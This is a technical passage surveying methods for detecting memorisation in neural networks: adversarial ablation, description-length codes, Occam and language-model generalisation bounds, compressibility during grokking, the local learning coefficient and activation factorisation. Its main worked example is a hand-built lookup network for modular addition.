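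Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the result also casts doubt on circuits found by simple switching. Lasy and colleagues, for instance, found their 14-edge circuit for recited text by copying activations, not by adversarial ablation. Its high faithfulness score does not rule out that other parts of the model contribute to the recitation.

### How much robustness to demand

No decomposition of the language model comes close to passing the test in full. The optimiser improves its masks in steps, and with more steps it finds more damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and clearly not robust at 160 or more.

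They also think demanding complete robustness would be a mistake. In a network with superposition, inactive components can each add a little noise to the output. Suppose 500 of them each add 0.1 and another 500 each subtract 0.1. The noise cancels when they are all on, and random partial ablation typically leaves an error of about 0.9. An adversary that switches off only the negative ones produces an error of 50. A test that demanded complete robustness would therefore reject the decomposition, even though the network does not really use any of these components on that input.

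To make this harder, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a whole batch of 128 text sequences with one set of masks. Noise that lines up on one input is unlikely to line up on all the others, whereas a systematic fault in the decomposition should do damage on many inputs. This restriction helps, but it does not establish how many steps a good decomposition should survive.

They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer and suggest choosing the standard according to the intended use. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would ablate the components that matter for biology and need the rest of the model to keep working. Robustness to this kind of ablation is important, but robustness to a rare combination that nobody would apply may not be. It is also unclear how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation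 of the whole model. Until someone settles this, a robustness score means little unless it is reported with the number of steps and the restrictions on the adversary.

### The lookup network passes

The same test gives a perfect score to a correct explanation of a network that only memorises. In the hand-built lookup network for addition, the weights of each of the 3,831 units, ReLU(x_a + x_b − 1), divide naturally into two rank-one components, one that reads the two input numbers and one that writes the stored answer. The constant −1 stays fixed because APD and SPD do not decompose constants. The resulting 7,662 components add up exactly to the network's weights.

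On the input 41 + 96, only the two components of that pair's unit are important. The adversary can set the reading component of any other unit to a strength m between 0 and 1, so that the unit computes

ReLU(m(x_a + x_b) − 1)

No other unit has both of its numbers present, so x_a + x_b is 0 or 1 and the value inside ReLU is at most m − 1. This is never above zero, so the unit outputs 0 and its writing component adds nothing, whatever its strength. The important unit still outputs 1, so the total for 24 does not change.

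No combination of masks can change the output, so the error is exactly zero after any number of adversarial steps. The decomposition is also as sparse as possible, with two important components on each training pair. On a held-out pair, every unit is inactive with or without ablation, so the decomposition correctly predicts that the network gives all 113 candidates the same total.

This result depends on the network having hard thresholds. If the constant is −0.5, units that share one number with the input are also active, and partial ablation changes their contribution. The stored answer still has the highest output, but the exact outputs change. About 67 more units would then count as important on a typical pair. The decomposition would be less sparse but would still truly describe a network that memorises.

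Adversarial ablation tests whether an explanation matches the network, not whether the network has learned a rule. An explanation with one component per training example amounts to a lookup table. If it passes the test, that suggests the network contains the table, while failure suggests the table is an artefact of the explanation.

A decomposition that passes can still help to determine whether the network memorises, because it shows how widely each component is used. In the lookup network, every component is important on exactly one training pair. In Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, two components that direct attention to recent words are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, while others are important only at the start of emoticons. But rare use does not prove memorisation, because a component that responds to emoticons in general can also work on text the model has never seen.

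## Counting the total description length

The total description length also counts the rows of a lookup table that a given input doesn't use. This measure comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. MDL treats learning as data compression, so the best model of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the model itself.

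### The two-part code

Suppose Alice has the 3,831 training pairs for addition modulo 113 together with their answers, while Bob has only the pairs. Alice can send Bob a model H, followed by whatever else he needs to recover the answers D. This is a two-part code, and its length is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits for the model and L(D | H) is the number of bits for the answers once Bob has the model. An answer to which the model gives probability p again takes −log₂ p bits, so a blind guess costs 6.82. As Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, the sum over the training set is simply the usual training loss, measured in bits.

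A network that fits its training set perfectly has an L(D | H) of almost zero, whether it has memorised the answers or learned the rule. Any difference in total description length between the two must therefore come from L(H).

Without a model, Alice sends each answer at 6.82 bits, for a total of 26,128 bits. If she sends the hand-built lookup network instead, she has to specify each unit's first number, second number and answer. Each is a choice among 113, so a unit takes 20.46 bits and the whole network takes 78,384. With output weights of 10, the corrections add only 28 bits. The lookup network therefore takes three times as many bits as the answers alone. Two thirds of those bits repeat the input pairs, which Bob already has, and if Alice leaves them out, she is sending a list of answers again.

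The rule fits in a nine-character program, (a+b)%113, which takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character and needs no corrections. The rotation procedure takes longer to describe, but even a 1,000-character program would need only 8,000 bits, less than a third of the bits needed to store the answers.

| Training pairs | Answers alone (bits) | Lookup network (bits) | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,820 | 20,461 | 72 |
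| 3,831 | 26,128 | 78,384 | 72 |
| 7,661 | 52,249 | 156,748 | 72 |
| 12,769 | 87,087 | 261,261 | 72 |

### Why growth is more telling than size

These figures are for the rule written as a program. If Alice instead sends the 226,000 weights of Nanda's transformer at the usual 32 bits each, she needs 7.2 million bits. That is 277 times as many bits as the answers take and 92 times as many as the lookup network takes, even though only the transformer has learned to add.

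Compressing the weights further doesn't easily solve this problem. The answers to all 12,769 pairs take only 87,087 bits, so Alice would have to describe the transformer in less than 0.39 bits per weight to beat a complete table. To beat a table of the 3,831 training answers, she would need less than 0.12 bits per weight. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, report that the best methods for rounding the weights of large language models reach 4 bits per weight or slightly less before performance suffers much. A two-part code of this type would therefore reject the transformer even though its mechanism is general.

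The small size of the task is part of the problem. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the full table for a modulus p has p² pairs, while the rule is still one shared operation. With a modulus of 997, the table would have 994,009 pairs and its answers would take 9.9 million bits. A transformer with the same layer sizes would need about 453,000 weights, because only its input and output tables would grow. If that transformer could still learn the rule, Alice could send its weights at 16 bits each and use over a quarter fewer bits than she would need to send the answers.

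An inefficient encoding of a network adds a large fixed number of bits to its description length, which can hide the difference between a lookup table and a rule. It has less effect on how the length grows with more training data. Each extra training pair adds 20.46 bits to the lookup network and none to the rule, so measuring the description length at several training set sizes is more informative than comparing one length with a threshold.

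Total description length can only detect memorisation if the length of the code for the weights depends on their values. At 32 bits per weight, the transformer takes 7.2 million bits whether it trained on 100 pairs or 10,000, so its description would not get longer even if it had memorised every pair. Qiu and colleagues object to measuring a network by its rounded weights for the same reason. A network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples must have a short description, since anyone could recreate it from its random seed and those examples, but its rounded weights take up as much space as before.

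How we should interpret growth in description length also depends on the task, because a model that learns facts, such as the years of treaties, needs more bits for each new fact.

### Sending the answers in order

The prequential code works for whole networks as well as for probes, and it avoids describing the weights. Alice and Bob first agree on a network, its starting weights, the training procedure and a seed for all the random choices. Alice encodes the first answer using the untrained network's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy. They both train on that answer, which leaves their networks identical again, and Alice uses the new predictions to encode the second answer. They continue like this to the end, so the total length is

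L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i)

where y_i is the i-th answer, x_i is its input, and p_i is the prediction of the network trained on the first i − 1 answers. By the end, Bob can train the final network himself, although Alice never sent him a single weight.

Retraining after every answer would take 3,831 training runs, so researchers usually send the answers in blocks and retrain between blocks. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this approximation. Blocks make the code somewhat longer, because the model encodes later answers in a block without having trained on the earlier ones.

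In the addition task, a network that only memorises does not help predict the next answer. Suppose Alice and Bob build the lookup network at every step from the pairs they have so far. The next pair is not among them, so sending its answer takes the full 6.82 bits. The total is 26,128 bits, exactly as many as sending the answers without a network would take.

Some memorisers do worse than this. In the variant with the constant −0.5, units that share one number with a new pair support wrong answers. With output weights of 10 and nearly 3,831 stored pairs, the network gives the right answer such a low probability that encoding that answer takes about 18 bits.

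Now suppose that a network starts to generalise once it has trained on 2,500 pairs. Alice needs about 17,050 bits to send the first 2,500 answers and almost none to send the rest. The total stays near 17,050 bits even if she sends all 12,769 answers, for which the lookup network would need 87,087 bits.

If the network needs all 3,831 pairs before it generalises, though, its code for the training set is as long as the memoriser's. The code lengths differ only if Alice also encodes the 8,938 held-out answers, which take about 61,000 bits with the lookup network and almost none with the rule. In effect, the prequential code is a series of held-out tests, since each answer is used first for testing and then for training.

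The prequential code length also depends on when training stops. For example, Nanda's transformer didn't generalise until about epoch 10,000. If Alice and Bob stopped each training run at epoch 2,000, the code would show no compression, even though the network would have learned the rule with longer training. The code measures a training procedure on a dataset, so an analyst who has only a finished network can't apply it without repeating the training.

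### Prequential and variational codes on images

Blier and Ollivier used these codes to test whether ordinary image networks compress their training labels. They also tried the variational code, in which Alice sends each weight only approximately. She describes it by a bell curve, and a wide curve costs fewer bits because it specifies the weight less precisely. The length is

L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_β[L(D | H)]

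where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand and β is the distribution Alice chooses after seeing the data. The first term measures in bits how far β is from α, and the second is the average cost of the labels when the weights come from β. Training can minimise this total directly.

The table gives the lengths in thousands of bits, with each network's test accuracy. MNIST has 60,000 training labels and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The lengths for the two codes that send the weights directly leave out the bits needed to correct errors, so the true totals are higher.

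| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Three networks with about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 have description lengths of over 428 million, over 14 million and 45,300 bits. These differences mostly reflect the choice of code. The first two results alone would suggest that image networks don't compress their labels at all. The prequential code needs about 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 bits for a blind guess among ten classes.

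The weak variational results surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training, unlike ordinary training, minimises its own code length. The networks with the shortest variational codes were also small and relatively inaccurate. Blier and Ollivier suspect imperfect optimisation or bell curves that fit the weights badly, but leave the question open. They doubt that the choice of α is the main cause, since several choices gave similar results. Their text gives slightly different variational figures from their table, including 24,100 bits for MNIST, but the ranking is the same.

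Confident mistakes lengthen the prequential code at the start, when a large network has trained on only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than random guessing after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images for its total code length to catch up with that of random guessing. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by switching between models as the data accumulated.

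They also proved that no code can compress random labels by a useful amount. For n random labels from K classes, the chance that any program can produce them in fewer than n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits is at most 2^−δ. The proof only has to count programs, because there are far fewer short ones than possible lists of labels. For 3,831 random answers to the addition pairs, the chance of saving more than 21 bits out of 26,128 is therefore below one in a million.

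In a related experiment, they trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational method. The code length settled at that of a blind guess, and the weights contained no information about the labels. With the true labels, about half of the description length was information in the weights. The random-label result applies only to the variational network, which did not memorise, although they take it to mean that networks trained on random labels learn nothing. Storing a random label takes as many bits as it saves, so storing it does not reduce the total that the method minimises. An ordinary network that reproduces random labels must have that information in its weights.

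### How many of the bits belong to the model

The prequential length covers the network and the labels together. One way to separate them is to subtract what the labels would cost with the finished network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the remainder the regret:

R = L_preq − L(D | final network)

The lookup network has a regret of about 26,100 bits, which is the size of its table. The network that generalises after 2,500 pairs has a regret of about 17,050 bits. Yang and colleagues prove that when networks fit their training data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The code for this description is based on the distribution of weights that training produces. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the regret correlated with the gap between training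 and test performance at above 0.9, and they could calculate the regret without held-out data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the cost of new labels instead:

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test

where L_test is the final network's average cost per held-out label and n is the number of training labels. This excess description length measures only what the network has learned that also helps with new examples. They show that its expected value is zero for random labels, because both terms grow by log₂ K bits with each label.

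The lookup network also scores zero, because its held-out answers take 6.82 bits each to encode, the same as its training answers did. The network that generalises after 2,500 pairs scores about 17,050. The excess separates the two much more clearly than the regret, which is 26,100 for the lookup network and 17,050 for the one that generalises. The excess can also be negative. Donoway and colleagues warn that this can happen when training continues too long and the network memorises training examples while getting worse on new ones, as with the confidently wrong −0.5 variant.

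Neither measure gives the length of the rule. The 17,050 bits encode the answers that the network needed before it found the rule, which can be written as a 72-bit program. Qiu and colleagues point out that the prequential code must transmit the exact training data, however little the network learns from it. They also object that subtracting the bits used for the labels gives only an estimate, because nobody could reconstruct the network from the remaining bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate, the area under the loss curve above the final loss, to separate a dataset's learnable structure from its random content.

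When researchers know the true source of the data, they can do this accounting for single examples. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) trains language models on six-token strings from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Encoding a string takes 35.44 bits if every token is treated as equally likely. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but nothing about individual strings, needs 20.93 bits to encode one of about two million grammatical strings. If a trained model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for a string from its training data, the further reduction must come from information about that particular string.

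The same comparison doesn't work for addition, because the rule already reduces the description length of every answer to zero and memorisation can't reduce it further.

### A guarantee from a short description

A short description can also guarantee that a network will do well on new data. Suppose each model h has a description of L(h) bits and no description is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every model then satisfies

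test error ≤ training error + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where "test error" means the expected error on the source of the data. This is often called the Occam bound.

The proof starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover all models at once, the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among them, giving each a share of δ × 2^−L(h). The condition on the descriptions ensures that these shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the square root. A model with a longer description gets a smaller share, so its margin ε is larger.

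For the lookup network, L(h) is 20.46n bits. The n cancels in the bound's added term, leaving √(20.46 × ln 2 / 2), or about 2.7, plus a negligible amount from δ. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, and more data doesn't help because the description grows at the same rate. For the 72-bit rule, with 3,831 pairs and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.083, so at least 91.7% of the rule's answers must be right. The true figure is 100%, but the bound uses only the program's length and its success on the training pairs.

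For a model with no training errors, the added term is below 1 only if the description takes less than 2.89 bits per example. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it adds nothing to what they already know. A vacuous bound is not evidence of memorisation. With 32-bit weights, Nanda's transformer has an added term of about 26, nearly ten times that of the lookup network.

### Bounds for language models

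For a long time, nobody could get a useful generalisation bound for a language model, because describing the weights took too many bits relative to the number of training examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. Its method restricts training so that the difference between the starting and trained weights has a short description. Larger models had more compressed representations and better bounds, which the paper takes as disproof of the claim that large language models are simply better at regurgitating their training data.

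Lotfi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, criticise these first results because the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. The bounds therefore give little information about models that people use. Such heavy compression was needed partly because the earlier method counted each document as one example, which made n small. Lotfi and colleagues count tokens instead and obtain non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

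*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grows in proportion to their size. Its generalisation bound depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded. The first stays constant as the models grow, but the other two fall, so the bound improves.

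Qiu and colleagues get still better bounds by coding the training process. A student network proposes training examples drawn from its own predictions, and a teacher network trained on real data picks which ones the student learns from. Someone who knows the student's random seed needs only the list of choices to repeat its training, and this list is short when the two networks make similar predictions. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes roughly 1 bit per parameter. Their bound on the loss per token has the form

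test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where V is the vocabulary size, Σ reflects the variation in the loss, and C is essentially the description length in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens.

At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes 0.05 bits per token, compared with 20.46 bits per example for the lookup network. C is then about 0.035. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the added terms come to about 0.64 plus 0.19 × Σ, in the same natural-logarithm units as the loss. For comparison, a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8. At 4 bits per parameter, the added terms are much larger, at 2.0 plus 0.37 × Σ.

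The bound also worsens when a model memorises its training data. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens and got the best bound after about one epoch. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the description grew fast enough to outweigh the improvement.

Such a bound has two limitations as a test. It applies to the student, which approximates an ordinarily trained model, and it covers only the average loss. A model with a billion parameters and a billion-bit description can't have stored most of its 20 billion training tokens, but it could still have memorised a very large number of passages.

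### Training for a short description

If description length separates rules from tables, one could train networks to minimise it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with the two usual penalties on weights. L1 adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, while L2 adds up their squares and keeps them small.

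Abudy and colleagues object to L1 and L2 because a small or sparse set of weights can still hold a great deal of information. A single weight between 0 and 1 with about 7,900 decimal places could store all 26,128 bits of the addition answers, yet L1 and L2 would treat it like any other small weight. Abudy and colleagues therefore write each weight as a fraction and count the bits for its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 needs few bits because it is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 needs more because it is 1,117/50,000. The description also covers the network's units and connections.

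They tested the penalties on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In aⁿbⁿ, for instance, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language, they ran an evolutionary search, which changes networks at random and keeps those with better scores. They included a correct network among the starting networks to see whether the search would keep it. The table shows how far the final network's loss on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

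| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One type of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two types of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested additions | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The English fragment shows the difference most clearly. Without a penalty, the network's description grew to 2,625 bits, even though Abudy and colleagues helped this search by limiting its networks to three times the description length of the correct one. The network's training loss was 4.0% below what the true grammar achieves, so it had fitted accidents of the training sample, and its test loss was 39.4% too high. The MDL search reduced a hand-built network from 870 bits to 414.

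However, MDL did not always keep a correct solution. For two types of bracket, it chose a network with a 327-bit description and a training cost of 2,130 bits, a total of 2,457. Another experiment found a correct network with a 490-bit description and a training cost of 2,122 bits, a total of 2,612. The slightly wrong network has the lower total because its errors add only 9 bits on this training set. With about 19 times as much data, the errors would add more bits than the shorter description saves. MDL therefore favours the best compromise between description length and fit to the available data, which need not be the true rule.

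The comparison has other limits. The description length changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent, the standard training method, can't minimise it. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the objective around a correct network and finds a highly irregular surface, whereas the L1 and L2 surfaces are smooth. When Abudy and colleagues used gradient descent on three of the languages, they had to leave MDL out. L1 and L2 again moved the networks away from the correct solutions, in one case from 0.8% above the optimum to 5.0%. But the team fixed the strength of both penalties at 1, whereas researchers normally tune it. The tasks are also tiny, and nobody has yet shown the same benefit in a transformer.

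A compression objective can allow some memorisation. In *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, Abudy, Lan and colleagues apply one to networks designed to store memories, where it determines which memories to keep and how many.

### Which code to use

The ideal measure would not depend on how networks are written down. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, comes closest. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because one can always add a translator between the languages. The constant hardly matters for a large dataset, but a translator of a few thousand bits would matter a great deal for a 72-bit rule.

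No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could search through all strings in order, find the first with a complexity above a billion bits, and print it. That program would itself be a short description of the string, which contradicts the string's high complexity. In practice, researchers can only find upper bounds. A short description proves that the data contains a regularity, but failing to find one doesn't prove that a network has memorised, since a better code may exist.

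Every practical code also involves a choice. Yang and colleagues note that the length of a two-part code depends on how finely one rounds the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that two-part and variational codes both need a seemingly arbitrary prior, which sets in advance which weights get short codes. It constructs codes for transformers that in theory avoid this by approaching the shortest possible description as resources grow. The prequential code moves the choice into the training procedure. If Alice and Bob agreed on a network with modular addition built in, sending the answers would take no bits even though the network had learned nothing. According to *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), the total is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only if one adds the description length of the learning algorithm.

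A very powerful code causes a different problem, because it can compress the lookup network. Since Bob already has the training pairs, Alice can send him a short program that builds one unit for each pair and connects it to the answer (a+b)%113. A 100-character program takes 800 bits, however many pairs there are, so the lookup network now passes both the size test and the growth test. The program uses a real regularity, but it does the addition while building the network, and the finished network still can't answer a held-out pair.

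One solution is to use a code that can list a network's weights but can't calculate them from a formula. Another is to scramble the answers before building the control, because Blier and Ollivier's counting argument then rules out any such shortcut. The Occam bound remains valid with the more powerful code because it doesn't allow descriptions to refer to the training sample. Alice would therefore have to specify which 3,831 of the 12,769 pairs have a unit, which takes about 11,200 bits. The added term is then 1.01, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

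## Measuring how far a trained network can be compressed

The prequential code requires retraining, so an analyst who has only a finished network has to work from its file of weights. Much of that file is noise left over from the random starting weights and from training. The analyst can estimate the description length by removing as much noise as possible without harming the network, compressing what remains, and measuring the size of the resulting file. As with other practical codes, this gives only an upper limit on the description length.

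### The compressed size rises, then falls

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured this size throughout training for the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. For addition and multiplication, it used a one-layer transformer with the same layer sizes as Nanda's, trained on 20% of the pairs. For subtraction and division, it used a two-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs.

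They first chose a tolerance ε for how much the loss may change. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and keep the fewest pieces whose strengths add up to a share τ of the total.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
3. Run the simplified network on the data, and reject it if its loss has changed by ε or more.
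4. Otherwise, compress the weights with bzip2, an ordinary file compression program, and record the size.

An optimiser repeats these steps with different values of τ and Δ and keeps the smallest file. In the main experiments, ε was 1.

A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 numbers, while k pieces take k × (128 + 512), so the first step saves space only if 102 or fewer pieces are enough. The rotation procedure should compress well because it uses one sine and one cosine for each of its five frequencies. Ten directions could therefore be enough for the table that turns the 113 input numbers into vectors.

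DeMoss and colleagues also trained their networks to be compressible. They added random noise to the weights every time the network computed an output, so the network could not rely on details finer than the noise, and later rounding did little damage. They used weight decay and also penalised the spectral entropy of each matrix,

H = −Σ σ̄_i log σ̄_i

where σ̄_i is the share of the total strength that belongs to piece i. With natural logarithms, e^H gives an effective rank. Four equal pieces have an effective rank of 4, while one piece with 97% of the strength and three with 1% each have an effective rank of about 1.2.

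In all four tasks, the compressed size of these networks rose as they memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without any of these penalties also grew more complex as they memorised, but they stayed complex and did not generalise during the experiment. DeMoss and colleagues found the same rise and fall at the other tolerances they tried.

The pattern is easy to miss with a weaker compression method. Running bzip2 directly on the weights gave files 30 to 40 times larger than the full method did, and their size hardly changed during training. Rounding without rank reduction gave files about twice as large as the full method, and for addition and subtraction it did not show the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay alone. A flat curve may therefore be due to the compression method rather than the network.

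The comparison with unpenalised networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise and a rank penalty should make weights more compressible whatever the network has learned. The fall within a single run is more convincing, since the penalties were the same before and after it. A network trained on random labels with the same penalties would be a better control.

A simple count gives the smallest file that a control trained on random answers could have. With 2,554 training pairs for addition, the random answers take about 17,400 bits. A tolerance of 1, in natural-logarithm units, allows at most 3,700 bits of corrections if the original loss was close to zero. The compressed control must take at least about 13,700 bits, or 1.7 kilobytes, except in very unlikely cases. A network that has learned the rule has no such minimum. In practice, the files are far from ideal. DeMoss and colleagues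 could not get a useful generalisation guarantee for any of their networks. For addition, that would have required a file smaller than about 920 bytes.

### What can distort the file size

The tolerance ε applies to the average loss, so a compressed network can meet it while failing completely on some examples. In the hand-built lookup network, deleting the unit for a training pair raises the loss on that pair from almost zero to 4.7, the loss of a blind guess. With ε = 1, an analyst could delete 811 of the network's 3,831 units and still accept the result.

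This is a greater problem for a network that combines a rule with stored exceptions. Suppose it answers with 99.5% confidence, and compression removes the exceptions but leaves the rule. Each lost exception then adds about 10 to the loss on its example. Exceptions could make up almost a tenth of the training set, and the compressed network could lose them all while staying within the tolerance. As Hooker's pruning experiments showed, a small change in average accuracy can hide large changes on unusual examples. An analyst should therefore check which training examples the compressed network gets wrong and repeat the measurement with a much smaller ε.

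DeMoss and colleagues point out that the tolerance can be chosen to minimise total description length, which is the bits for the simplified network plus the bits for corrections. This rule would delete the entire lookup network, because its units take three times as many bits as the answers they store. The resulting empty network wouldn't tell an analyst what the original contained.

The file also includes bits unrelated to what the network has learned. The transformer's 512 units could appear in any order without changing its outputs, but the file records one particular order, which takes about 3,900 bits. For the lookup network, the order of the units accounts for about 40,000 of its 78,384 bits. A compressor that sorted the units first could save most of this. Such overhead matters less when comparing the same architecture at different times than when comparing two architectures.

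The choice of compressor matters for rules too. Bzip2 exploits repeated sequences of bytes but can't detect that a column of rounded numbers traces a cosine. It therefore stores the rotation network's waves as tables of values, although a short formula would do.

Simpler measures of complexity don't need a compressor, but they have worse problems. The number of parameters doesn't change during training, so it can't show the switch from memorising to generalising. The size of the weights does change, and earlier accounts of grokking relied on it, but small weights can still hold a great deal of information. Abudy and colleagues raised this objection to L1 and L2 penalties, and DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay did keep information in the fine detail of their weights.

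The size of the weights can also change without changing the function. In the lookup network with output weights of 10, we can double a unit's two input weights and its constant, and halve its output weight, without changing any of the network's outputs. The sum of the squares of those four numbers then falls from 103 to 37.

### The local learning coefficient

Rounding tests one way of changing the weights. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, considers all small changes at once. Take every setting of the weights near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume of that region. As ε gets small, the volume follows

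V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced λ, the local learning coefficient, as a measure of the complexity of one trained network. When m is 1, halving the permitted error takes λ more bits of precision in the weights.

For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect and λ is 1/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance ε shrinks the area by about 16%. A model with d weights has λ = d/2 if its loss rises quadratically in every direction, but neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the loss, so λ can be much smaller.

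Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the weights:

λ̂ = nβ (average L(w) − L(w*))

Here w* is the trained weights, L is the training loss, n is the number of examples and β is 1/log n. The average is over the weights that noisy gradient descent visits while an added term pulls it back towards w*. If the loss at these weights is barely higher than at w*, the estimate is low.

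Lau and colleagues' coefficient estimates matched the theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, one of the few cases where those values are known. They also trained ResNet18 image networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. The settings that gave lower coefficients also gave higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss of zero. Lau and colleagues can't check the absolute values for these networks, so they rely on comparing networks that differ in only one setting.

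Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected the coefficient to file size. They proved that a two-part code exists whose excess length over the ideal code grows as λ log n, and argued less formally that rounding within a tolerance ε should take about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. To test this, they rounded Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. For each one, they found the smallest number of allowed weight values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

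Models with higher coefficients (λ) needed more values, and straight lines fitted long stretches of training with an R² of about 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Urdshals and colleagues describe the line in one place as relating λ to the number of bits and in another to the number of values. The formula predicts a straight line for bits. The two relationships can't both be exactly straight, because the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of values.

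A bigger reservation is that λ and the number of values both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues observe that plotting the number of values against training steps gives similar curves, so the good fit does not show that λ explains compressibility better than training time does. Other kinds of compression matched λ less closely. The results of rank reduction mostly followed λ but levelled off late in training for the largest model, and pruning gave curves too irregular to compare.

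The absolute estimates of λ are also far too low, in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With λ = 500, a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000007 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic and warn that they depend on the sampler's settings. Their experiments test a trend and give no threshold for memorisation. The Pythia models also memorise and generalise at the same time, so a rise in λ could come from either.

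The estimate could fail on the lookup network. With output weights of 100, this network gets every training pair right with almost complete confidence. At the strength of pull that Urdshals and colleagues used, a typical disturbance would change each weight by about 0.06, which would leave the right answer far ahead on every pair. The training loss would stay close to zero and so would the estimated coefficient, making a lookup table look like the simplest possible network. This would not contradict the theory, because the theory concerns a minimum of the expected loss on new data, and a memorising network may have reached only a minimum of the training loss.

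### Compressing the activations

Another approach leaves the weights alone and compresses the activations. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, fed a network 50 images of the same class and collected one layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. They then approximated it as

A ≈ UV

where U has k columns, V has k rows, and neither contains negative numbers. This is non-negative matrix factorisation, and it describes every image as a sum of the same k patterns. They put the approximation back into the network, measured accuracy, and repeated this for different values of k. The area under the resulting curve is large if a few patterns are enough.

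They reasoned that a network that has learned what the examples in a class have in common should treat those examples alike in its later layers, while one that has memorised them should need many patterns to represent them. They tested 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Networks trained with more random labels generally lost more accuracy when compression was applied in the later layers.

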